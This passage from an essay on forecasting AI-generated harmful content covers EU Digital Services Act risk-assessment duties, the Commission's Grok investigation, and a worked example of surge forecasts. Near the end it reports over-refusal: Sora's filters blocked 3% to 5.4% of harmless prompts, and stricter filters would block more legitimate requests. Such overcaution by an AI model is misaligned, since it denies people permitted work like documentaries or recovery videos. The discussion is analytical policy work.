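The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring such forecasts. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and also before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must consider how severe and probable the risks are, and the possibility that illegal content will spread rapidly and widely. Article 35 requires measures to reduce the risks. The law doesn't specify a method or require a number, so a company can formally comply with a rating such as "low".

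The investigation of Grok tests these duties. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions. It also extended an older investigation into X's recommender systems, so it is examining both the generator and the feed. According to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*, one question is whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before deployment. Bellissens (2026) notes in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that X must now produce one.

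A report written after the event can't show what X would have forecast, so the duty to report before deployment is the most valuable part of the law for forecasting, as long as regulators enforce it. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has.

Because of the 45-million threshold, a new app from a company without a large platform has no such duty on launch day, even if it gains a million users in a week. Britain's Online Safety Act also covers smaller services and requires a new risk assessment before a significant change to a service's design. In the United States, the Consumer Federation of America counted 38 states with laws against AI-generated intimate images made without consent. These laws punish harm after it occurs and generally don't require companies to predict it.

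### Why forecasts with drift may be too high

A developer who adds imitation to every forecast will often be wrong. In most chains of language models, content becomes less intense at each step, so a generator may tone down what people give it. Repeated videos tend to draw less engagement than originals, and requests to Grok apparently began to fall a week before X introduced any limit. In ordinary chat, forecasts that assumed no change were about as accurate as OpenAI's much more elaborate replay.

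Companies also intervene, and any forecast that extends a growth rate over months assumes that nobody will. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reports that eight days after Sora opened, users were complaining that they could hardly make anything without a violation error. Two weeks after the surge began, X blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). OpenAI eventually withdrew Sora.

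In the example, suppose the share grows by half each day for three days, and then fatigue and moderation cut it by 30% a day. On day ten there would be about 280 bad items, fewer than at the start. The ten-day total would be about 14,400, or 44% more than the 10,000 expected without imitation. The forecast that ignored imitation would have been much closer to this total than the forecast of 170,000.

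The peak matters separately from the total because moderators have to cope with the worst day, which in this version had 3.4 times the expected number. Many harms, such as the spread of a woman's altered photo, also can't be undone when the trend ends.

Overestimates can also do harm, because developers would naturally respond to a high forecast by tightening their filters. In OpenAI's tests of Sora, the filters blocked 3% of harmless prompts in the violence category and 5.4% in the self-harm category. Stricter filters would presumably block more of them, including requests from people making war documentaries or videos about recovery from self-harm.

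It will also be hard to learn from such mistakes. If a company tightens its filters because it forecasts a surge, and no surge comes, the forecast may have been wrong or the stricter filters may have worked. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call predictions that undo themselves self-negating. The company can get around this by making a separate forecast for each filter setting, for example 20,000 bad items a day with the current filters and 2,000 with stricter ones, and then applying the stricter filters in some regions before others. Results from the regions that get them later would show whether the first number was right, although people there would bear the harm in the meantime.
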